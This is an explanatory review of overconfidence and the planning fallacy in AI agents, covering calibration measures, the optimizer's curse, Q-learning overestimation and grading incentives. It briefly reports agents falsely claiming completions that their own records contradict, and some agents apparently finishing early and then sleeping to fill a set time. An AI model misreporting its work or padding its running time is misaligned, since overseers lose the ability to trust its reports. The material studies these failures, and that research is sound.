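# Overconfidence and the planning fallacy in the plans of AI agents

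## Overconfidence and the planning fallacy, and how to measure them in an AI agent

Overconfidence is the tendency to rate one's own chances, abilities or knowledge more highly than the results justify. The planning fallacy is the related tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take or what they will cost, even when similar projects have run over before. Psychologists have studied both since the 1970s. AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with little human direction, now make plans too. Their users rely on those plans to decide which tasks to delegate, how large a budget to allow and how closely to check the result. Researchers can test directly whether agents make the same errors, because they can give an agent the same question and task repeatedly.

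*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with a software engineer who is considering having a coding agent fix an error in an authentication service. Separate agents, running on the same underlying model as the coding agent, estimate its chance of success. Before the work starts, an agent reads the code and estimates 72%, because the error message points directly to the problem. The estimate rises to 78% midway through the work and 92% once the patch is finished. An agent told to look for faults still estimates 85%, but the patch fails.

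Nobody in that case asked how long the repair would take. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents "How long will it take you to complete this task" and then ran each task in a separate session, with a timer the agent could not access. Over 222 tasks, all three agents had a median forecast of 15 minutes. Their median running times were between 6 and 13 minutes, so they typically overestimated how long a task would take, whereas people tend to underestimate it.

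The agent in such a test is a model together with its harness, the software that gives the model tools, files and a loop in which to act. The agent repeatedly reads output, writes out its reasoning and takes an action. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a trajectory as the sequence of these observations, reasoning traces and actions, which serves as the full record of a run. A plan is what the agent intends to do, such as find the missing method, add it and check that the service works. Every plan implies forecasts about success, time and cost, whether or not anyone asks for them.

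Agents are now good enough for these forecasts to matter, but their abilities are still very uneven. In the *AgentTime* runs of autumn 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored 72 to 78% on DeepSWE, a set of long software engineering tasks, and 63 to 74% on OSWorld 2.0, where an agent operates a desktop computer. The same models scored 0 to 34% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the computational results of published research, and 3 to 11% on AssistantBench, which consists of slow web searches. Such an agent is very useful to someone who can predict which tasks it will fail.

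### Three senses of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three errors that psychologists had been calling by one name. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, as when a student believes he got five answers right on a ten-question quiz but got three. Overplacement is rating yourself too highly against others, as when a student believes her score is the best in the class but half the class did better. Overprecision is being too certain that a belief is accurate. When researchers ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains a figure such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain the true figure less than half of the time.

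If we find one of these errors, we can infer little about the others. On hard quizzes, people overestimate their scores but believe they did worse than others, while on easy quizzes they underestimate their scores but believe they did better than others.

Most tests of agents measure overestimation. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) subtract a model's actual success rate from its average stated probability of success. Kaddour and colleagues do the same calculation, and both groups call a positive result overconfidence.

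These tests ask about one task at a time, which makes their results ambiguous. Moore and Healy point out that someone who is too sure of having got a particular item right has both overestimated his performance and been too certain of a belief, and that his answer can't separate the two. The 92% on the authentication patch has the same ambiguity. Asking for a score over many items avoids this problem. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko came close to doing so in a preliminary study, where agents had to rebuild a program from its compiled form and then guess, on a scale from 0 to 100, how well they had done. The researchers compared the guess with the share of hidden tests that the program passed.

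Overplacement has received less attention, both in people (roughly 5% of the studies Moore and Healy counted) and in machines. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) adapts their experiment by instructing a model to answer as a randomly chosen person, an expert or a layman, and compares the over- or underconfidence of these personas with the model's own. Because the "others" are the same model under different instructions, the comparison probably captures the model's picture of other people better than any real difference in ability. *AgentTime* tests overplacement more directly by asking Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Both models expected to be slightly faster than other frontier agents, but whether that is overplacement depends on how fast the other agents are.

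The clearest results on overprecision come from questions rather than tasks. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate quantities roughly, giving ranges that should contain the true answer 99% of the time. The ranges contained it 65% of the time. The closest test for agents is *BAGEN*, in which Lin and colleagues replay a recorded run turn by turn. At each turn, the agent must either give lower and upper bounds on the budget it still needs or declare the task impossible. On a set of real software repairs, the bounds of five models contained the true value between 6.5% and 44.3% of the time. Overprecision may explain only part of these misses, because a range can miss by being too narrow or by being in the wrong place. Lin and colleagues find signs of both. Hit rates fall as the midpoint of the range becomes more biased (a correlation of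 about −0.67) and rise as its width becomes more adequate (about 0.62).

### The planning fallacy

The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky named the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a research report for the US Department of Defense that they turned into a journal article in 1979. They observed that scientists and writers are notorious for underestimating how long a project will take, even after much experience of missing their own schedules. They also cited a study that had found a similar bias in engineers' estimates for repairs to power stations. They attributed the error partly to wishful thinking, but noted that it often occurs even when planners are penalized for underestimating.

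The planning fallacy concerns people's own plans, and it persists even though they know how their earlier plans turned out. Underestimating a kind of job that nobody has done before is a mistake, but it isn't the planning fallacy, because there is no record to neglect. The social psychologist Buehler and two colleagues later studied the fallacy in experiments on how people predict their own completion times.

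Kahneman and Tversky explain the planning fallacy by the kind of information people use. Singular information is about the case at hand, such as the plot and author of a new novel. Distributional information is about how similar cases came out, such as the usual sales of novels. A planner who works from singular information goes through the parts of the job and adds up how long each should take. Kahneman and Tversky called this the internal approach, now better known as the inside view. In the external approach, or outside view, the planner treats the job as one of many and asks "how long do such projects usually last?"

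The inside view produces forecasts that are too low because a plan describes the case in which nothing goes wrong. A building goes up on time only if no delivery is late, no strike occurs and the weather holds. If there are ten such disturbances, each independent and with a 5% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. People don't intuitively see how quickly small risks add up. According to Kahneman and Tversky, adding time for slippage rarely helps enough, because the new estimate stays too close to the original. Knowing a project in detail can make the forecast worse, since it makes the project seem unique and past projects seem irrelevant.

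Planners can take the outside view without working out how this particular plan might fail. Even the wording of a question can prompt them to take it. Someone asked by what percentage a project will exceed its budget is likely to think of past overruns, while someone asked what it will cost starts listing components. Reference-class forecasting, which *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes as a way of taking the outside view, gives planners a routine for doing so.

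The definition is hard to apply to agents because an agent in a fresh session has no memory of its earlier runs. It has only what its training text contained about how long such jobs take, and much of that text describes people at work. A forecast that is too low is therefore not enough to show the planning fallacy in the full sense. An experimenter would also have to give the agent a record of its past runs and check whether it ignores them when forecasting. Barkan and colleagues did something similar for forecasts of success, leaving earlier attempts and their outcomes in the model's context.

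People also sometimes overestimate how long a task will take. Moore and Healy cite studies in which they did so for short tasks. Most of the agent runs in *AgentTime* were short by human standards, so an overestimate does not by itself show that an agent differs from a person.

Agents, like people, also have some control over how long they take, so an agent can make a forecast of an hour come true by filling the hour. In another experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for a set time. In 14 of the 158 GPT-6 Astra runs whose transcripts they could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then slept. For their main forecasts, they took the forecast in one session and timed the work in another, which keeps the forecast from influencing the run.

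### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Suppose an agent gives an 80% chance of success on each of ten tasks and succeeds on four.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If an agent is well calibrated, the tasks it gives an 80% chance of success should succeed 80% of the time. If only 40% of them succeed, the agent is overconfident by 40 percentage points on those tasks.

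Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. This agent gave every task the same probability, so every pair is a tie and its AUROC is 0.5.

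The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. Each of the four successes contributes (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and each of the six failures contributes 0.8² = 0.64, so the average over the ten tasks is 0.40. If the agent had forecast 40% every time, the average would be 0.24, though its discrimination would still be at chance.

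| Forecasts on ten tasks, of which four succeed | Overconfidence | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 40 points | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 40% on every task | none | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 90% on the four successes, 70% on the six failures | 38 points | 0.30 | 1.0 |

The third agent in the table is almost as overconfident as the first, and its Brier score is worse than that of the agent that said 40% throughout. But its forecasts are the only ones of the three sets that an engineer could use to decide which patches to check by hand. Anyone who knows the agent's record can correct its probabilities afterwards, but no correction can rank the patches if all ten forecasts are the same.

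If the true chance of success is p and the agent states q, the expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). With p at 0.4 and q at 0.8, this is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40, the score in the first row. Only the first term depends on q, and it is smallest when q equals p. The agent therefore gets its best expected score by stating the true probability. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

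Many papers also report the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort forecasts into bins (all those between 70 and 80%, for example), find the gap between the average forecast and the success rate in each bin, and average the absolute gaps. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, note that this measure cannot distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, and they calculate the signed difference separately.

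Forecasts of time should likewise be checked both for their average level and for how much they vary with the task. In an early *AgentTime* study, two agents forecast about an hour and a half for most programs they had to rebuild. Claude Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average and looked well calibrated, while GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes and looked four times too pessimistic. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fitted the logarithm of the forecast to the logarithm of the actual time and found slopes of 0.24 and 0.19, where a slope of 1 would mean that forecasts were proportional to the actual time. Neither agent could tell long jobs from short ones well, and Opus 4.8 looked calibrated because its average time happened to be close to its usual forecast.

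### Errors that resemble a biased forecast

One patch failing after a forecast of 92% is very little evidence of overconfidence, because about one in twelve such patches would fail even if the forecast were exactly right. Kahneman and Tversky distinguish bias, where errors lean one way, from confusion, where they scatter, and it takes many cases to detect bias. Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks, on which agents reviewing finished patches with GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a success rate of 73% on average, while the actual rate was 35%. Chance shifts a success rate measured on 100 tasks by about five points either way, so it does not explain a gap of nearly 40 points.

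Random error can also produce a systematic bias, which is harder to rule out. Suppose a quiz taker expects to get five out of ten on a typical quiz but gets three on a hard one. Her sense of how she did is imprecise, so she sensibly combines it with her prior expectation and guesses four. She has overestimated her score without being vain or careless. On an easy quiz, the same reasoning would lead her to guess too low. Moore and Healy derive this from the ordinary rules of probability, and Michael and colleagues consider it the simplest explanation of the hard-easy effect, the finding that overconfidence grows with difficulty and turns into underconfidence on easy tasks.

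Michael and colleagues found that pattern in language models too. They asked 11 models to guess a person's age at death and to state the probability that the guess would fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, then compared the answers with real probabilities from US life tables. For the 1-year margin, the models stated an average probability of 34.2%, but the real figure was 9.6%. As the margin widened, they tended towards underconfidence. A test made up only of hard tasks will therefore tend to show overconfidence, and the agent tests tend to be hard. The three models Kaddour and colleagues tested succeeded on 22 to 35% of tasks.

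I doubt — no such explanation can carry the whole weight, though.

On average, a mixed guess like this falls between the starting expectation and the true value. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 22% of the tasks but, on review, predicted 77%. Noise could produce that prediction only if the model had started from an expectation of at least 77%, which would already be a bias because it is so far above the actual results.

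Overconfidence is different from lack of skill. An agent that fails nine tasks in ten and gives itself a 10% chance each time is weak but perfectly calibrated. Barkan and colleagues controlled for skill in one experiment by offering each model a series of paid programming contracts, half of which it could complete. Each success earned a dollar and each failure lost one. Accepting every contract or declining every contract would earn nothing on average, so a model could make money only by predicting which ones it could complete. Lin and colleagues measure skill and forecasting separately by recording the run first and asking for estimates afterwards. They find only a weak relation between the two (a correlation of about 0.35). On a search task, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (75.8% against 71.1%), but its estimated ranges contained the true cost less often (23.1%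 against 36.5%).

Finally, an agent may give a false report on purpose. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build other agents to order, found that the builders "claim completions their own records contradict". A forecast can be wrong in good faith because the outcome does not exist yet, but a claim of completion can be checked against the work already in the trajectory. A contradiction proves that the claim is false, but proving intent would take further evidence, such as reasoning in which the agent notes the failure just before it reports success. Research on people has to make the same distinction. A 2009 article by Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, which Buehler recommends on the planning fallacy, offers delusion and deception as two models of why large infrastructure projects go wrong.

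Decisions with something at stake can help distinguish honest error from exaggeration. In the contract experiment, models accepted and declined work roughly as their stated probabilities implied, although those probabilities were too high. A model that was exaggerating its chances would have had reason to decline more often, so the result suggests honest error, at least in that setting.

Three questions about agents remain open. The first is whether they show these biases when they plan, and in which form. The second is whether training reduces the biases, either through lessons in judgement like those people receive or through post-training, the stage that turns a model that predicts text into an assistant or agent. The third is whether the findings on people carry over to agents, and Michael and colleagues give reasons to expect either answer. A language model might not share the error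 if people are overconfident because they want to think well of themselves, but it is likely to share it if the cause is that people have only a noisy idea of how well they are doing.

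## Theory: why choosing among plans produces optimism

A planner can be too optimistic without wishful thinking. It only has to estimate the value of several plans imperfectly and choose the one with the highest estimate. Kahneman and Tversky blamed the planning fallacy partly on wishful thinking, and it is hard to say whether a language model has anything like it, but a model that chooses plans this way can be too optimistic even if it doesn't.

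### The optimizer's curse

Suppose an agent has ten ways to move a database to a new server, each worth exactly 50 points to the user. The agent estimates each plan's value separately. Its estimates are unbiased (right on average), but each contains a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The agent picks the plan with the highest estimate. That estimate averages about 65 points, although the plan is worth only 50.

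Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out a short proof. Write V for a plan's estimated value and μ for its true value, and call the chosen plan c and the truly best plan b. Then:

V(c) − μ(c) ≥ V(c) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b)

The first inequality holds because no plan has a higher true value than b, and the second because no plan has a higher estimate than c. Which plan is b doesn't depend on the agent's estimates, so its error V(b) − μ(b) is zero on average. The chosen plan's error is always at least as large as b's, so its average is zero or more. That average is above zero if noise sometimes gives another plan a higher estimate than b. This result holds regardless of the shape of the error distribution.

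With equally good plans and independent, normally distributed errors, the expected excess is 0.56 standard deviations for two plans, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives about 2 for thirty plans, and the figure for a hundred is 2.51. The excess keeps growing, but so slowly that going from ten plans to a hundred adds about as much as going from one to four.

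The excess is largest when the plans are equally good, because the choice among them then depends only on luck. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, recalculated the excess for three plans whose true values differ. If the values are one standard deviation apart, the best plan is chosen 73% of the time and the excess is 0.54. At a spacing of two standard deviations the excess is 0.21, and at three it is 0.07. The original paper gave an excess of 0.22 for a spacing of one standard deviation, so the excess shrinks much more slowly as the spacing grows than its readers would have thought.

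The errors also have to differ between plans. Smith and Winkler give the example of several ways to develop an oil field that all depend on one estimate of how much oil it holds. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good, and choosing among them adds nothing to the error. If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. An agent that overrates its own programming skill probably does so in every plan it considers. That is an ordinary bias, and the optimizer's curse adds to it.

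The curse can occur at every decision in a plan. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman describes a decision tree in which chance first determines the situation and the planner then picks the better-looking of two options. A planner who values the whole tree by averaging the winning estimates will overvalue it, because averaging cancels the random errors but not the upward bias in each winning estimate, which can be as large as 0.56 standard deviations. If the decisions follow one another and their values add up, the biases add up too. Five stages with three equally good options each would lead the planner to overestimate the total value by 4.25 standard deviations of a single estimate.

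### The Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with what one would have expected of such a plan beforehand. Suppose the true values of comparable plans have a mean of m and a standard deviation of τ, the errors have a standard deviation of σ, and both are normally distributed. The corrected estimate is:

m + (V − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

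Let m be 50 and τ be 10. If σ is also 10, the agent should move each estimate halfway back to the mean, so an estimate of 70 becomes 60. With more careful estimates, where σ is 5, the 70 becomes 66. With rough ones, where σ is 20, the 70 becomes 54.

This removes the curse because the corrected figure is the average true value of plans with that estimate. The agent chooses based on the estimates, and the correction already accounts for them, so knowing that a plan was chosen adds no information about it.

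If all the estimates are equally noisy, the correction keeps the ranking the same and changes only what the agent should expect and budget for. But if some are noisier than others, it can also change which plan ranks first. For example, if a novel plan has an estimate of 70 with a σ of 20, and a familiar plan has an estimate of 62 with a σ of 5, the correction lowers the estimates to 54 and 59.6, which puts the familiar plan first.

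To do this, the agent needs to know how good comparable plans usually are, how much they vary, and how accurate its own estimates are. Ben-Haim asks of such probability distributions, "Where do you get these pdf's?" Wrong values can leave much of the bias in place. If the agent in the first example assumes that comparable plans are worth 65 on average, with a τ of 10, it will lower an estimate of 70 only to 67.5.

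Part of the answer can come from the estimates themselves, through a hierarchical model. The estimates for the ten database plans have a standard deviation of about 10. An agent that knows its errors are about that large can infer that the plans hardly differ, and should move all ten estimates close to their average of around 50. But it still has to know the size of its errors, and comparing the plans won't reveal a mistake that affects all of them. For that it needs the results of past projects. The prior mean m is in effect the outside view, and the correction determines how far the planner should move towards it.

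### Chains of steps

A plan with twenty steps, each of which works 95% of the time, succeeds only 36% of the time if the steps are independent and all of them have to work (0.95²⁰). An agent that believes each step is 99% reliable will expect the plan to succeed 82% of the time. An error of four percentage points per step, which would be hard to notice in any one step, becomes an error of 46 points in the forecast for the plan. The optimizer's curse could easily cause an error of four points per step if the agent considers several ways of doing each step and keeps the one that looks most reliable.

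However, 99% can be correct if the agent repairs failed steps. Suppose it notices and repairs four failures out of five. Each step then eventually succeeds 99% of the time, and 82% is the correct forecast. An agent that multiplied the steps' success rates without counting repairs would forecast 36%, which is far too pessimistic.

Repair seems to matter in practice. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (2026) compares two ways of planning with a language model, one of which adds a second model to check predicted states. Assuming errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in ten steps was 97.8% for the ordinary planner and 75.3% for the one with the check. Yet in live tests with GPT-4o-mini on four planning benchmarks, both planners completed every task, even though 17.6% of the states the ordinary planner described were hallucinated. The tasks may have been easy, but multiplying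 the error rates would still have predicted success on them very poorly.

### Skewed durations

Time forecasts would have a related problem even if every step succeeded. Most steps take about as long as usual, but a few take many times longer, and none can take less than zero time. The distribution of durations therefore has a long right tail, and its most likely value is below its average.

In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the duration follows a normal curve. If a step has a median duration of 10 minutes and the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.8, the most likely duration is 10 × e^(−0.64), or 5.3 minutes, and the average is 10 × e^(0.32), or 13.8 minutes.

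| Forecast for ten such steps | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Sum of the most likely times | 53 |
| Sum of the medians | 100 |
| Expected total | 138 |

Even if a planner correctly identifies the most likely time for every step, the job will take on average 2.6 times as long as the sum of those times and will almost never finish on schedule. Adding the median times is better, but the job would still finish on schedule only about one time in six. The planner has to add the average times, which means allowing on every step for delays that usually don't occur.

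The problem remains when agents work in parallel. If ten agents' durations are normally distributed with a mean of an hour and a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the last agent finishes after about 75 minutes on average. The arithmetic is the same as in the optimizer's curse, with the slowest of ten durations in place of the highest of ten estimates.

These calculations show how an agent could underestimate its running time without any human failing. The agents Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested typically overestimated theirs, so either they didn't add up most likely times or something else raised their forecasts by more than that method lowered them.

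### Overestimation in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward, met the same bias years before Smith and Winkler named it. In Q-learning, a standard method, the system stores an estimate Q of the future reward from each action in each state. After taking an action and receiving a reward r, it moves the estimate for that action towards:

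r + γ × (the highest Q among the actions available next)

Choosing the action with the highest Q means choosing among noisy estimates. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this makes the resulting values too high on average, even when the errors average zero. If n actions are equally good and the errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, the average excess is γε(n − 1)/(n + 1), where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For five actions and a γ close to 1, the excess is about two-thirds of ε, the largest possible error.

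The next update then starts from the inflated value, so the excess can build up along a path. Thrun and Schwartz calculated how accurate the estimates must be for a path of 60 steps with five actions at each step and a reward of 1 at the end. In the unfavourable case they analysed, learning should fail if ε exceeds about 0.009. They also trained a simulated robot to reach a goal, and with one type of neural network the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, even though no reward was larger than 1.

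*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) found the bias in DQN, a system that had learned to play many Atari video games at human level. The games were deterministic and the network was flexible, which favours accurate estimates, but DQN still overestimated its future scores, in some games vastly. In two games with extreme overestimation, its actual scores fell when the overestimation began. The paper also proved that the bias can arise even if the errors aren't random or independent. If all m actions are equally good, and the estimates of their value are right on average but have a mean squared error of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)).

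Overestimation doesn't always harm decisions. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to every value leaves the ranking unchanged, so an agent that overrates all its plans equally will still pick the best one. But it will accept jobs it should have declined and ask for too small a budget.

Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, had already proposed a remedy. The system learns two sets of estimates from separate experience, then uses one set to pick an action and the other to value it. If an action is picked because the first set overestimates it, there is no reason to expect the second set to overestimate it too. In the Atari tests, a version of this method brought the estimates much closer to the scores the system achieved, and the scores themselves improved in several games.

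The remedy can also make estimates too low. Suppose one action is worth 60 and another 50, and the first set of estimates picks the better one 80% of the time. The second set will then give an average value of 58. That is correct for the action the system picks, but Q-learning should use the value of the best action, which is 60, so the value the system passes back is 2 too low on average.

An agent that has to forecast its plan should answer 58. It could choose a plan in one session and have a second session estimate the chosen plan afresh. This only works if the two sessions make independent errors, and sessions of the same model may well make the same mistakes. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewing agents used the same model as the coding agent and were still far too optimistic.

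### Planners that exploit errors in their model

Some planners try out actions inside a learned model of the world before they act. The search then favours actions that the model wrongly rewards. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021), a simulated robot had to swing a ball into a cup. A common failure was a plan that moved the ball through the bottom of the cup, which was possible in the learned model but not in the simulator.

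Planning produces more optimism than picking the highest of a few estimates, because a planner can search through millions of action sequences. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, the search can lead to situations unlike anything in the training data, where the model is least accurate and nothing limits how favourable its errors can be. Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) describes the result as a policy that looks good in the model but fails in the actual environment.

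*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes the idea precise by defining a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real environment ranks them the other way round. The paper proves that if a planner may use any policy, including ones that change over time, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all the same. It also derives a planning horizon within which these reversals stay below a chosen size. The theorem shows that a misleading pair of policies exists, but a planner may not encounter it, and we can't infer from a wrong ranking how much the planner will overrate its choice.

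Measurements of that amount vary. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), the gap between predicted and actual reward was small on a task where the system swings a two-part pendulum upright, probably because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares planners on a navigation task and finds all of them too optimistic, by 2.05 to 2.19 units of reward when they looked 10 steps ahead and by 2.41 to 2.56 at 30 steps. The planner that relied on gradients alone was the most optimistic at 20 and 30 steps, but the researchers found no evidence that a planner combining gradients with random sampling exploited the model more than sampling alone did. Most of the optimism seems to have come from training the value estimates to aim above the average outcome.

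Language models can also serve as the simulator. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) had an agent plan in a game simulated by a language model, then replayed its orders in the real game engine. When the model also had to predict the other players' actions, the plans did better in the simulation than in the real engine. In a related test, the agent used the model to choose among candidate actions. As the number of candidates grew, the estimated gain rose but the actual gain did not, as the optimizer's curse predicts.

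Such a planner can do worse than one that doesn't look ahead at all. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reports a simulated software project in which a simple rule with no lookahead scored 5.0, while looking two steps ahead with a language model as the simulator scored 0.0. Part of that failure may be a parsing problem, since the program treated every reply it couldn't parse as "nothing happens". Looking three steps ahead with a simulator written in code scored 7.5, as high as planning with the true environment.

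### Grading that rewards every attempt

The way developers score models can add to the optimism that comes from how an agent computes its forecasts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right would average 0.1 points by guessing and none by saying "I don't know". Abstaining is never the best choice. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined work this way, including SWE-bench, where a software patch either passes the tests or fails.

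If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a model gains on average from answering only if its probability of being right is greater than the threshold t. The penalty is 3 points for a threshold of 75% and 9 points for a threshold of 90%.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version that *Nature* published in 2026, tests four models on 4,326 factual questions under rules equivalent to these, which the models were given. All four scored below zero at both the 75% and 90% thresholds, so each would have done better by never answering. The paper also shows why developers might hesitate to fix this. Making Gemini 3 Pro abstain when two of its answers disagreed reduced its errors but also cut its score under ordinary grading from 71% to 61%.

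The argument explains confident attempts better than it explains inflated forecasts. Under right-or-wrong grading, an agent could attempt every task, state a 10% chance of success each time, and lose no reward, because the grading ignores the stated probability. It therefore neither rewards nor corrects exaggeration. But if attempts in the training data come with confident language, a model may learn both together. A reward that also scores the stated probability would remove this gap in the grading.

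### Would a capable agent correct itself?

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems will tend towards rationality whatever their goals are. A system that makes inconsistent or badly informed choices wastes resources it could have used for its goals. If it can examine and modify itself, it has a reason to find and fix the fault. On this view, an agent that keeps overrating its plans will run out of time and money, trace the losses to its forecasts and adjust them.

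This argument is strong when the bias is large and steady, because the adjustment is simple. An agent that knows its success rate is 40 percentage points lower than it predicts can subtract 40 points from its prediction.

An agent has to measure its bias before it can correct for it, and that takes many completed tasks. Chance variation makes even a hundred tasks barely enough to reveal a bias of 10 percentage points. If each task takes a day, that is over three months of work for a single agent. The agent also needs to learn which attempts really failed, and it never learns how the plans it rejected would have gone. An agent that starts every session without memory can't keep such a record, but its developer can keep one across thousands of runs. The correction is therefore more likely to come from training or from the harness than from the agent's own reflection.

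An agent can be unbiased even about plans it understands poorly, if it knows how large its errors tend to be and shrinks its estimates by the right amount. It would stay overconfident if it misjudged its own accuracy, but better feedback can correct that. One commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* expects the problem to be about as serious for a superintelligence, because the universe will always be more complex than any model of it. Kalai and colleagues likewise note that no AI can escape the limits of computational complexity. But these limits only force an agent to be uncertain, which it can allow for when it shrinks its estimates.

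Removing a bias can also take more effort than it is worth. In *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020), the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths judge a way of thinking by weighing the value of the decisions it leads to against the computation it takes. In work with colleagues, they apply this idea to anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting figure. If someone improves an estimate in small steps, it makes sense to stop once the next step would improve it too little to justify the effort. The final estimate then remains biased towards the starting point. An agent that starts from the schedule in its plan and adjusts for possible delays might stop early for the same reason.

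This explains small errors in low-stakes decisions well. It doesn't explain why an agent would stay wrong by 40 points about high-stakes ones, since applying a known correction takes almost no computation. It also doesn't predict optimism in particular, because an agent that starts from too high a figure and stops adjusting early will be too pessimistic.

Omohundro's argument also assumes that overconfidence is harmful. In *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2011), Dominic Johnson and James Fowler modelled a contest in which it can help. Two individuals each decide whether to claim a resource. If only one claims it, that individual gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger one gets the resource. Each claims the resource if it believes it is stronger, but neither can judge the other's strength exactly. When the resource is valuable enough compared with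 the harm from fighting, individuals who overrate their own strength do better than those who judge it accurately, because they claim resources that the accurate ones would leave to a rival.

Overconfidence is useful in the model because it makes up for a crude rule for making claims. An agent that can work out expected payoffs doesn't need it. Suppose the resource is worth 10, the rival claims it half the time, and an agent would win only 30% of fights, with fighting reducing its payoff by 2. Claiming brings 10 when the rival stays away and an average of 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1 when it doesn't, so the expected payoff is 5.5. An agent that does this calculation will claim the resource even though it knows it would probably lose a fight.

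Competition between agents might still favour exaggeration. If a user gives each job to whichever agent quotes the lowest price, the winning quote will tend to be too low even when every agent quotes honestly. Economists call this the winner's curse, and Gelman notes that its mathematical structure is similar to that of the optimizer's curse. If low quotes win work and nobody penalizes overruns, developers also have a reason to prefer agents that quote too low. The bias would then cost the user money and benefit the developer, and under Omohundro's argument neither the agent nor its developer would have a motive to remove it.

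### The size and direction of the error

The formulas give the size of the bias for given inputs, but nobody knows most of the inputs for a real agent. If an agent's estimates of success have an error of 10 percentage points and it compares three equally good plans, the curse adds 8.5 points. With an error of 20 points and ten plans, it adds 31 points, or about 15 points if the errors have a correlation of 0.75. An agent may also consider only one plan, in which case there is no selection.

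Kaddour and colleagues found a gap of nearly 40 points with GPT-5.2-Codex, which is large even on this scale. To produce it by selection alone, an agent would have to choose among ten equally good plans with independent errors of about 25 points each. The reviewing agents in that test judged a single finished patch, so most of their optimism must have come from something else, such as a general tendency to overrate such work.

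Theory doesn't settle whether an agent's forecasts of time and cost will be too low or too high. Skewed durations and choosing the plan with the lowest forecast push forecasts down. Ignoring the agent's ability to repair its mistakes pushes forecasts of failure up, and an agent that learned typical durations from text about people at work may forecast far more time than a machine needs. The net effect can differ between quantities, even for the same agent on the same task.

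## Tests of agents' predictions of their own success

The two most detailed studies of overconfidence in agents are by Barkan and colleagues (December 2025) and Kaddour and colleagues (February 2026). Both found that agents expect to succeed far more often than they do, but the studies disagree about whether agents' confidence rises or falls as they work.

### Forecasts before the work

Barkan and colleagues began with the 1,140 tasks of BigCodeBench, each of which asks for a Python function that passes a set of tests. Each model read a task and estimated, as a percentage, its chance of solving the task in one attempt. It wrote the code in a separate conversation. The researchers warned each model that failing after a positive forecast would be "a very costly mistake", which gave it a reason to be careful.

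A reasoning model can solve a short task in its hidden reasoning before it says whether it will succeed, and its answer is then no longer a forecast. The researchers therefore tested Llama, GPT and Claude models that had no hidden reasoning or had it switched off. Reasoning might still improve forecasts on short tasks, although it didn't help in a later experiment on longer ones.

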